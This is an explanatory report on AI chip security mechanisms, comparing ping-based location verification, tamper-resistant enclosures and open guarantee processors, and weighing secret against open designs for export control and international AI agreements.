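# Secret or open designs for AI chip security mechanisms

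## What chip security mechanisms do and who has to trust them

A chip security mechanism is a feature in or around an AI chip that reports or limits the chip's location or activity. AI chips are the processors companies use to train and run AI models; the best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and many American lawmakers and researchers now want the chips themselves to reveal smuggling and tampering. Some researchers also want to use such mechanisms to verify agreements about AI between rival states. The design requirements differ between these two purposes, especially on whether the maker should publish the design.

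Suppose a server full of Nvidia chips is shipped to a data centre in Malaysia. Each chip supports a location check, in which trusted computers in the region periodically send it a signal and time its reply. A broker buys the server through a shell company and sends it on to Shanghai, where the new owner wants to fake the check so that the chips still appear to be in Malaysia. The less the owner knows about how the chips resist tampering, the longer this may take. A few years later, the US and China negotiate a limit on the largest AI training runs, and the US proposes the same check for chips in China's declared data centres. Chinese engineers ask to see how it works. If the manufacturer refuses, the engineers cannot rule out that the check could also be used to spy on the chips' work or switch them off, and their government has good reason to reject the proposal.

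Chip smuggling is now common. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. According to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), the indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went through Malaysia and Singapore to China on false end-user paperwork. Investigators in such cases worked from shipping and payment records, months or years after the event. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace other routes, including purchases by universities.

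Nobody knows how many chips have gone this way. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The median number of physical chips is lower, about 466,000, because many of them were newer and more powerful than the H100.

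Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the figure in two ways. It first compiled indictments and press investigations, whose allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up that total by assuming that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion is detected. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales volumes. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. This rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the detection rate is a guess, informed by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Customs records are also consistent with large-scale diversion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

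### The parts of a mechanism

A chip security mechanism starts from a secret key, a number stored in one chip that lets it sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that chip. An attestation is a signed statement about a chip's identity or the software it is running. James Petrie, a compute security specialist quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), says Nvidia's chips already have a suitable key on the die, the piece of silicon itself. Extracting the key would take highly specialised tools.

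Firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, determines what the key signs and when. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, thinks an update could add a location check to existing chips. This works only if the owner can't reinstall an older version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that chips such as the H100 appear to have protection against this, but that it is probably too weak, so a secure version might need new chips.

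The root of trust is the small part of a chip that checks firmware before it runs. The chip's other security checks depend on it, so if it accepts false firmware, the later checks can't be relied on. A maker can build it to a secret design or a public one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions two open-source designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, which some researchers recommend for a guarantee processor. This is a small, separate processor that monitors an AI chip and signs claims about how the chip is used.

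Sensors protect these mechanisms against physical tampering. They may detect an abnormal voltage or temperature, or a break in a covering. A tamper-responsive mechanism then erases keys or disables the chip, while a tamper-evident one only has to keep traces that an inspector can find later. The secure enclosure is the physical barrier around the chip that detects or resists tampering, and it often contains sensors. Makers have the most to keep secret about sensors and enclosures: which sensors there are, where they are, what readings trigger them, and how the barrier is built.

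The last part is a server outside the chip, run by the manufacturer, a government or a third party both trust. It sends challenges, checks signatures and keeps the records. The operator can publish the server's software while keeping its own keys secret.

Only the keys have to be secret for a mechanism to work. A maker can decide separately whether to keep the firmware, the root of trust, the sensors and the enclosure secret.

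### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Ping-based location verification needs few of these parts. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and stops the clock. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore gives the greatest possible distance in kilometres as D = 200 × T, where T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. A landmark measures the round trip, so each millisecond it records corresponds to at most 100 km of distance. A round trip of 10 ms, or 5 ms each way, puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the measured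 time includes the chip computing its signature, the true distance is smaller than this limit.

IAPS illustrated the method with real network timings. A signal between a data centre in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka took 4.665 ms one way, which places the chip within 933 km of Osaka, and no part of China is that close. From Shanghai the signal took 24.24 ms, which gives a circle with a radius of 4,848 km that includes much of China and all of Japan. The second result cannot rule out China, which is enough to open an inquiry, but it does not prove that the chip is there. With several landmarks, the chip must be where their circles overlap.

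This method is less precise over ordinary networks, which are much slower than light because cables bend and traffic takes detours. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At 100 km per millisecond of round trip, 356 ms gives a circle with a radius of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so a delay that long rules out no location. Landmarks therefore have to be near the chips and have good connections.

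Variation in reply times also makes the check less accurate. To avoid accusing honest owners, a verifier must set the time limit above the slowest honest reply, and each extra millisecond allows a chip to be another 100 km from its claimed location. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated the check over an ordinary 5G mobile network and found that honest replies differed by up to 39 ms, which would allow a chip to be about 3,900 km away from that location. A low-latency 5G service, with the radio built into the chip's package, cut the variation to 2.6 ms and the distance to about 260 km. Their simulated cell served one device and carried no other traffic, so a real site may do worse.

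An owner who controls the network can easily delay the chip's reply, but that only widens the circle the chip could be in and makes it look more suspicious. The owner can't make the reply travel faster than light. Radio and laser signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, which is faster than signals in fibre, and a cautious verifier can base the bound on that speed instead. A 10 ms round trip then places the chip within 1,500 km. IAPS expects many chips with honestly reported locations to fail this stricter test, perhaps more than half. However, an owner couldn't defeat it with any cable they could lease or lay.

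The bound on the chip's location depends on physics, on a landmark whose timing can be trusted, and on the key being inside the chip that answers. Having the chip's complete design drawings would not help anyone shrink the circle that the bound defines.

Location methods without this basis did badly in the most thorough recent comparison. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed five kinds: visits by inspectors, inspection by mail, inspection by video, inventory software and geolocation. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. As Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, published in October, only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also fell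 short on verifiability or accuracy. For example, IAPS reports that researchers deceived a GPS receiver with about $200 of equipment. Satellite signals also often fail to reach chips inside a data centre.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with the value of a single large smuggling case. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations and wants inspectors to follow up on what the timing checks find. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool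 Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It also cannot locate a chip until someone installs it and connects it to a network, so it misses chips still crated in a warehouse.

Nvidia has started on a weaker version. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the US, newer firms that rent out computing power, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates location from server data and signal delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). When the service was still voluntary, Rajaraman and colleagues objected that the software runs on the customer's own machines and the customer can remove it. A requirement gives Nvidia grounds to act against a customer who removes the software,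 but the customer still controls it.

### Secret keys and secret designs

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key. He argued that too many people handle a cipher system for its workings to stay secret through a war, whereas a key is short and an army can change it.

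If every chip has its own key, a thief who extracts one key can impersonate only that chip. But hundreds of thousands of chips share the same design, and the manufacturer cannot make it secret again once people have learned it. A mechanism that relies on a secret design may therefore fail on every chip at once. Engineers disparagingly call this reliance "security through obscurity".

Kerckhoffs held that a system must not need a secret design, but this leaves open whether keeping a sound design secret does any good. He was also writing about ciphers, where the enemy has the message and perhaps the machine but not the key. The owner of a smuggled chip physically holds the key, though it is locked inside the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access may be able to extract the key, after which the timing check would locate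 whatever device holds the copy. They propose recognising each chip by its small physical peculiarities instead, and re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests.

A key stays in its chip only if the sensors and barriers around it work, and no mathematical proof can guarantee that they will. The timing protocol could be published without harm, but it is harder to decide whether to publish the layout of the sensors that guard the key.

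### Three adversaries

How difficult a chip is to secure depends on who is attacking it. A commercial smuggler buys chips and resells them, using shell companies and false papers. Such smugglers have little technical skill and give up when disguising a shipment costs more than the shipment earns, so even a check that works only most of the time hurts their business.

An owner who tampers with chips has physical possession of them and can buy equipment, hire specialists and lose a few chips to experiments. Rajaraman and colleagues design against an owner who controls the software around the chip, its network, its power supply and the room it stands in, but they assume that the chip's package resists tampering, which is the point in dispute. The risk of getting caught may not deter such an owner much, because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI points out.

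A state with a laboratory can spend years taking chips apart layer by layer, and it may also have agents inside the companies that make them. IAPS, which sorts attackers mainly by their resources and their fear of being caught, puts rogue states and their intelligence agencies in its top class, "openly adversarial". It calls for provably secure software or hardware against them, and lists treaty verification among the applications that need this standard. Ansari, whose own tiers are commercial, non-state and nation-state actors, thinks this standard is the wrong target and would settle for tamper-evident hardware, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of interference at nuclear sites. The disagreement matters because a mechanism that only has to show tampering is easier to build than one that has to withstand a national laboratory.

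*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar) suggests that mechanisms built for export controls could later monitor international agreements on AI, so the state with the laboratory may also be the partner in the agreement. China would then be the host, the state whose facilities are under inspection, and would have to trust an American-designed mechanism inside its own data centres. It does not trust such mechanisms today. In the summer of 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, alleging that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down on command (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). A backdoor is a hidden function or deliberate weakness that lets its maker spy on, control or bypass a system. A host that cannot inspect a design has to rely on the maker's assurance that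 it contains none.

The inspector (the state doing the checking) has the opposite worry, that the other side will defeat the mechanism. American officials would have to assume that Chinese laboratories were trying to do so, with plenty of smuggled chips to practise on. Drawings that could reassure some Chinese engineers would also help others attack the mechanism, and both groups may answer to the same government. If an agreement also covered chips designed in China, China would hold the secrets for those chips and American inspectors would ask to see the drawings.

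## The case for keeping the design secret

Companies that build tamper-resistant hardware usually keep its defences secret. Supporters of this practice accept Kerckhoffs's principle for ciphers but argue that it does not apply to physical barriers.

A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. An attacker who has read the full specification still has to search through them unless they find a mathematical shortcut, which cryptographers have publicly looked for over decades. For many systems, cryptographers can also prove that breaking them requires solving a well-studied problem they believe is hard. That belief could be wrong, but everyone knows the security depends on it.

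Nobody can prove that a metal box with sensors in it is secure, because the proof would have to cover every tool an attacker might use, including tools that do not exist yet. Each sensor responds to one physical quantity, such as voltage, temperature or light, and only within a certain range. Designers choose sensors that catch the attacks they know about and then test the box against those attacks, so a box that passes may still fail against an attack nobody thought to try.

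Attackers can also practise on chips of the same model, because their sensors are in the same places. An attacker can ruin ten chips to learn where the sensors are and then open the eleventh, whereas practising on a cipher reveals nothing about anyone else's key. A published layout would spare the attacker the loss of ten chips and months of work. The maker cannot move the sensors in chips it has already sold. If outside reviewers found a weakness in a published layout, attackers could use it at once, but the maker might have to wait for the next generation of chips to fix it.

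Supporters of secrecy still think a design should be as strong as the maker can manage. They argue only that the same design takes longer to defeat when the attacker has to work it out first.

### What makers of certified hardware publish

The closest existing products to a protected AI chip are hardware security modules, which are cards or boxes that hold cryptographic keys for banks and governments. The US government tests them under FIPS 140, a standard with four levels. At Level 4, the highest, a module has to detect physical intrusion and erase its keys.

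Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted four devices with the Level 4 rating, sold by IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. They found little public information about how these devices resist tampering. They wrote that this is probably because security through obscurity is common in hardware security, where attackers have more of an advantage than in cryptography. That is an inference, and a wish to keep designs from competitors would also explain the lack of public information.

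The public certificates for IBM's 4769 card and the newer 4770 list the approved algorithms, part numbers and firmware versions, but on physical protection they mention only a "secured tamper responding hardware boundary". The certificates are *Certificate #4553* (2023) for the 4769 and *Certificate #4558* (2023) for the 4770, both from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the testing programme. An independent laboratory, atsec, tested both cards, so IBM keeps the design secret from the public but not from every outside examiner.

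Both certificates expired on 21 September 2026. All certificates under the old standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to historical status that day, according to *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*, an announcement from Utimaco, another maker of these modules. NIST's *Modules In Process List* of 30 November 2026 shows two versions of the 4770 still under review for the new standard, FIPS 140-3. The Private Machines device, the ENFORCER R1, was also certified under the old standard, and NIST's *Certificate #3932* describes it as a Level 4 enclosure. Its successor, the R2, was awaiting review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. The R2 is not among the 172 modules named on the November list, but it could be one of nine others left unnamed. The certificates lapsed because the standard changed, so their lapse is not evidence that anyone has defeated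 the devices.

Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of the four devices, although someone had broken an older IBM coprocessor. They were unsure how well the current devices would resist a state-backed attacker. The lack of known breaks is weak evidence that secrecy helps, because few outsiders have a reason to spend a year attacking such a device, and an intelligence agency that succeeded would be unlikely to announce it.

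Petrie and Aarne want their proposed system to be open source so that outsiders can look for backdoors. But they treat the guarantee processor and the secure enclosure as separate parts that different companies might make, so an open processor could sit inside a secret enclosure.

Some enclosures might depend less on hidden sensors. Petrie and Aarne describe one with a conductive mesh in its wall. The device derives its secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, which differ slightly between units. Cutting the wall changes these properties and destroys the key. Publishing the design of this mechanism, called a physically unclonable function, would not reveal the key of any particular unit. However, deriving the key can take seconds, and some attacks are faster. The enclosure may therefore also need active sensors, which respond in milliseconds, and the maker would still have a reason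 to hide their locations.

### How evaluators score a secret design

Laboratories that certify smart cards have to decide how much protection a secret design adds, because their scoring system gives points for it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sets out the EU's rules in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). It adapts the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which draws on the experience of evaluators and card makers. The points used below come from version 2 of ENISA's document, which the EU's certification group endorsed in March 2025. The document's online entry, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (ENISA, 2024), lists that version as the one that now applies. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers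 larger equipment in protective cases, but the smart-card rules fit a mechanism inside a chip better.

Evaluators divide an attack into identification and exploitation. Identification means devising the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation means repeating it on another card, given the instructions. Evaluators score each phase on the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of sample cards and equipment it needs, then add the two scores. A higher total means a harder attack. A product resists attackers of "basic" ability if the total is 16 to 20, "enhanced-basic" at 21 to 24, "moderate" at 25 to 30 and "high" at 31 or more. Below 16 it gets no rating.

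An attack scores more points for knowledge the more closely the maker guards the information it uses. In the identification phase, public information scores 0. "Restricted" information, which customers can get under a non-disclosure agreement, scores 2. "Sensitive" information, which only certain teams inside the company can see, scores 4. "Critical" information, limited to people who strictly need it, scores 6, and "critical+" information, known to a few individuals, scores 9. The people with access can include employees of other firms, because ENISA counts subcontractors in development and production, such as the firm that makes the chip's masks, as part of the maker's organisation.

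Knowledge of the design normally adds nothing in the exploitation phase. Whoever devised the attack has already put what they learned into the instructions, so the next attacker does not need the design documents.

In a hypothetical example, a specialist takes more than a month to devise an attack on a location check, using fewer than 30 chips and equipment that costs between €10,000 and €200,000. A competent technician can then repeat the attack on another chip in less than a week with similar equipment. The table shows the attack's scores against a public design and a restricted one.

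| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time: over a month, then under a week | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise: expert, then proficient | 5 | 2 |
| Samples: under 30, then under 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment: specialised in both phases | 3 | 4 |
| Knowledge of a public design | 0 | 0 |
| **Total with a public design: 24** | **14** | **10** |
| Knowledge of a restricted design | 2 | 0 |
| **Total with a restricted design: 26** | **16** | **10** |

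Secrecy adds two points. An attack that takes more than a month to devise also scores two points higher than one that takes just under a month, and three points higher than one that takes less than a week.

The two points lift the product from "enhanced-basic" to "moderate" only because 24 is the highest "enhanced-basic" score. A product that started at 26 would rise to 28 and stay "moderate". If someone posted the restricted documents online, every chip of the first design would fall back to 24.

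Guarding the design more closely raises the score further, up to a limit. If the maker treats the layout as "critical", an attack using stolen drawings scores 30. An attacker could instead work out the layout from purchased chips, without inside knowledge. This might take experts in two fields (7 points instead of 5), up to 100 chips (2 instead of 1) and equipment costing over €200,000 (5 instead of 3), for a score of 29. Evaluators rate the easiest attack, so keeping the layout secret raises the chip's score from 24 to 29. Guarding the layout as "critical+" would raise the score for the stolen-drawings attack to 33, but the chip's score would stay at 29 because an attacker could still take purchased chips apart.

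The smart-card scale probably understates how much an attacker would have to spend on sample AI chips. Going from 30 samples to 100 adds one point, which is reasonable for cheap plastic cards, but at an assumed price of $30,000 per AI chip, the extra samples would cost about $2 million. On the other hand, the scale hardly accounts for attackers who can spend years on a chip, as a state laboratory may. Its longest time band starts at four months, and ENISA says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product.

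Makers can also restrict access to their test chips, even if they publish their designs. Evaluators sometimes use test chips called "open samples", on which they can run their own software and switch off some protections. An attack that needs an open sample scores 9 extra points if the maker never lets one leave the company, compared with 6 for an attack that needs design documents at the "critical" level.

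### Secret trackers in shipments

American investigators already use secrecy against smugglers. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they thought were likely to end up in China. The shipments included servers from Dell and Super Micro. In one 2024 case, investigators put large trackers on the shipping boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Resellers in China told Reuters that they routinely check shipments for trackers.

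This is good evidence that secrecy helps an investigation, but weaker evidence that it would protect a mechanism built into every chip. Investigators choose a few suspicious shipments and need each tracker to stay hidden for a few weeks or months. If a smuggler finds one, investigators lose that case but can hide the next tracker somewhere else. A chip's sensors stay in the same place for years, in hundreds of thousands of chips, and many of the chips' owners have time to look for them.

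Even if the mechanism's design were public, investigators could still keep secret which shipments they were following, when they would next check a chip's location and which data centre they would visit.

### What secrecy costs a smuggler

A simple calculation shows which smugglers a secret design would hurt. Let N be the number of chips and v the premium on each, meaning the sale price in China minus the cost of buying and moving the chip. Let F be the one-time cost of learning to defeat the design, and m the cost of then defeating it on each chip. The smuggler's profit is

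N·v − F − N·m.

Secrecy mostly raises F because an attacker has to learn the design only once. For the same reason, ENISA normally counts knowledge of the design only in the identification phase.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the premium is $10,000 per chip and the cost is $1,000 per chip. Learning to defeat the design costs $1 million if it is public, roughly the price of 30 ruined chips, and $3 million if it is secret, the price of 100. A smuggler with 200 chips makes $800,000 if the design is public and loses $1.2 million if it is secret. A smuggler with 10,000 chips makes $89 million if it is public and $87 million if it is secret. Secrecy raises the break-even point from 112 chips to 334, so it stops the small smuggler but reduces the large one's profit by about 2 percent.

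Smuggling operations of the larger size appear to exist. The Earthmade indictment alleges more than $300 million of servers, which would be about 10,000 chips if each chip accounted for $30,000 of the price. If one group defeated the design for $3 million and served the whole trade, the cost would fall to about $6 per chip, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips.

Raising m reduces a large smuggler's profit far more. If the cost of defeating each chip rose from $1,000 to $5,000, the profit on 10,000 chips would fall from $89 million to $49 million, even with a published design. One proposal that Ansari describes might raise m by scattering up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which would check for a valid licence and could shut off essential circuits. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. An attacker might have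 to deal with many blocks on every chip, although Ansari notes that they would be exposed across its surface, with no single barrier around them.

A maker could also make the smuggler pay F repeatedly by changing the sensor layout between batches. If the 10,000 chips came from ten batches and each batch needed a new attack, the smuggler would pay $30 million to defeat secret designs or $10 million to defeat published ones. The smuggler's profit would be $60 million with secret designs and $80 million with published ones, so secrecy would now reduce it by a quarter. However, the maker would have to design and test ten layouts, and an attacker who had defeated one might be able to defeat the next for much less.

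Supporters of secrecy can reply that small operators matter, and that money is only part of what deters them. A smuggler who does not know what sensors a chip contains cannot be sure of avoiding them all. If one chip in five erased its keys and stopped working, a smuggler handling $30,000 chips would lose an average of $6,000 per chip, before counting lost sales. That would wipe out most of the $10,000 premium. A large operation could afford to practise until the failures stopped, but a broker with 200 chips might give up.

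Delay also does more harm with AI chips than with many other products. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that an older generation of chips stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. A six-month delay would use up between an eighth and a fifth of that period. Chinese buyers with few alternatives may want older chips for longer, which would reduce the loss.

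Small operators could avoid both problems by paying a specialist to defeat the chips' security. ENISA's scoring assumes that whoever devises an attack shares it fully with others, but ENISA concedes that rival criminal organisations may not do so. They have less reason to withhold an attack if they can charge for it. A specialist who served fifty brokers with 200 chips each could recover the $3 million by charging only $300 per chip, and the brokers would not need to learn how the design works. Secrecy would then protect the chips only until such a service appeared. How much it reduces smuggling depends on how long that takes and how much of the trade small operators handle.

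The calculation does not apply to a state that wants to evade an agreement, because such a state does not need to resell the chips at a profit and an extra $2 million would be trivial for a national laboratory. Secrecy could still delay such a state, but it would also make an honest host less willing to accept the mechanism.

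## The case for an open design that any state can inspect

A state that installs a rival's mechanism in its data centres takes several risks. The location check that the US might propose for China's data centres could secretly copy training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and send them to an American agency. It could contain a hidden command that shuts the chips down, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan. Its maker could also have deliberately left a flaw in it. If American data centres used the same mechanism, American companies might use the flaw to hide a forbidden training run while Chinese companies kept to the limit.

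China would fear spying and shutdown as a host, and a deliberate flaw as an inspector. The flaw may be the hardest of these to prove, because it can look like one of the many honest mistakes engineers make.

### Why a denial settles so little

A chip maker would deny putting in a backdoor whether or not it had, so its denial gives a foreign official no reason to change their mind. An inspection can give them a reason if the inspectors have a fair chance of finding any backdoor that exists.

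Suppose the official starts with a probability p that the design contains a backdoor, and the inspectors would miss a real one with probability q. If they find nothing, and never raise a false alarm, the probability falls to

pq / (pq + 1 − p).

In an example with invented figures, the official initially sees a 20 percent chance of a backdoor (p), and inspectors would miss a backdoor 30 percent of the time (q). A clean inspection lowers the official's estimate to about 7 percent. If inspectors would miss 90 percent of backdoors, the estimate falls only to about 18 percent. A denial leaves it at 20 percent, because a denial is equivalent to an inspection that misses every backdoor.

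A company's denial can also be sincere but wrong. An employee working for an intelligence agency might have added the flaw without telling the company, and a later firmware update could add a function the chip lacked when the company issued its denial.

Nvidia ran into this problem when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned it over the H20 chip on 31 July 2025. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts who said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator asked Nvidia to explain itself and submit proof. Nvidia probably could not have proved that a function was absent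 without submitting the design itself.

Nvidia first responded that its products had no backdoors for remote access or control, according to Qian's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (2025). On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A week later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been discouraging companies from using the H20 for the past few weeks, above all for government and national security work. Distrust may not have been the only motive, because China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

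Events in Washington have since given Chinese regulators more evidence to cite. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". His account is compatible with Nvidia's denials, which concerned what its chips already contained. But a foreign buyer also has to consider what Congress may require next year.

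More recent Chinese remarks have been less pointed. On 9 November 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about a Reuters story that 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, and that China was approving them. *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应* (孟, 2026) records the reply of the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who said China's position on American chips was consistent and referred the reporter to the responsible authorities. Guo did not mention backdoors. If Reuters is right, China will accept closed American chips when it needs them enough. It might still refuse a mechanism built solely to report on its data centres to a rival.

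### Nvidia's published tracking software

Nvidia has published part of its monitoring system. In December 2025, it announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence, which it described as an optional service that customers would install themselves and that could read data from GPUs but not change their settings. It also promised to publish the agent, the program that runs on the customer's servers and sends data to Nvidia's cloud service.

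Nvidia kept that promise. Nvidia (2026) lists version 1.2.1 of the agent, dated 28 April 2026, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse the code. Nvidia's *Development* explains how to build the program from its public repository. A suspicious engineer in Shanghai can therefore read the code, compile it and save its output to a local file to see what the agent would send.

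However, the agent is the least sensitive part of the system. To check a chip's integrity, the agent collects measurements that the GPU signs with a key certified by Nvidia's root of trust. According to Nvidia, its own attestation service then compares these with reference values from its firmware builds and returns a pass or a fail. Someone who has read every line of the agent's code still has to trust Nvidia's firmware, root of trust and reference values. The integrity check also works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence could therefore monitor the H20, the chip that started the dispute, but could not check its integrity, because the H20 belongs to the older Hopper generation.

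Nvidia decided to make its chip-location service compulsory for neoclouds outside the US within a year of calling it optional. Nvidia says the service lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia had not given a starting date or said whether the rule covers older equipment. It also cautioned that the service is not a built-in GPS tracker or a remote off switch. Nvidia could make this change without hiding anything in the code, so a foreign state that has read a mechanism's code still needs to know who can change the terms of its use.

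### A small open processor beside a closed chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed mechanism that rival states could both inspect. The proposal comes from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The mechanism would be open source and would have to withstand tampering by states.

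The manufacturer would put an AI chip and its memory inside a secure enclosure, together with a guarantee processor. All data and instructions passing between the AI chip and the outside world go through the guarantee processor, which can also read some of the chip's internal state. It encrypts outgoing data so that only the intended recipient can read it, and signs its own statements with a secret key.

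Guarantee processors in different enclosures can exchange signed messages and combine their results. Suppose an agreement limits each training run to 10²⁶ operations, and a Chinese company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run uses about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip, and the processors then add up their counts. The inspector receives a signed statement that the total was below the limit, without learning the exact total, the number of chips or anything about the model.

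If the enclosure detected tampering, it would erase the secrets on both chips, and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues want this response to be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. That would address the fear of a hidden kill switch, provided the host can see how the enclosure works.

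Updates raise the same fear more visibly. The guarantee processor could require new firmware at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the AI chip if none arrived. It would accept only updates signed by enough of the parties named in advance. If the US alone could sign them, it could stop China's chips within three months by refusing to sign. The proposal leaves open whether the chip's owner, a group of states or someone else would approve updates. It also includes a version that verifies claims without enforcing any rules. A cautious host would probably prefer this version, which Petrie and colleagues argue would give states no new coercive power.

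With a separate guarantee processor, a chip maker can publish the part of the design that matters most to the host and keep the AI chip proprietary. An AI chip contains years of work on speed and efficiency that its maker does not want competitors to copy. Petrie and Aarne point out that a guarantee processor can be smaller and simpler and needs less performance, so its maker could publish the design without revealing those trade secrets. Reviewers would also have much less to read. They contrast this with the Intel Management Engine, which is built into many Intel chips and runs closed code that is deliberately hard to analyse.

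A guarantee processor spread throughout the AI chip would be harder for an attacker to disable than a separate one, but outsiders would struggle to audit it and other manufacturers could not easily reuse it. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping it in a distinct block on the chip, so that the maker could publish the block's design separately from the rest. They estimate that adding such hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that replacing the older chips used in frontier development would bring the total to between 3.7 and 7.9 years. An add-on processor could be ready sooner but might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

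Three of the 25 design requirements address a foreign state's fears. Requirement 11 rules out backdoors for secret surveillance or control. Requirement 12 rules out intentional security flaws that would let insiders bypass the guarantees. Requirement 13 calls for third parties to be able to verify that the system is operating as expected. Without it, a state would have to take the maker's word that the other two had been met.

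The AI chip itself could still contain a backdoor. In one version of the proposal, called the interlock design, the guarantee processor has direct access to the chip's data path, so verification does not require trusting the chip's internal operation. A spying function in the AI chip would have to send its data out through a processor the host had inspected. But a hidden timer could disable the chip on a certain date without receiving any signal. China already takes that risk with every American chip it buys, and an open guarantee processor would not remove it.

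### OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4

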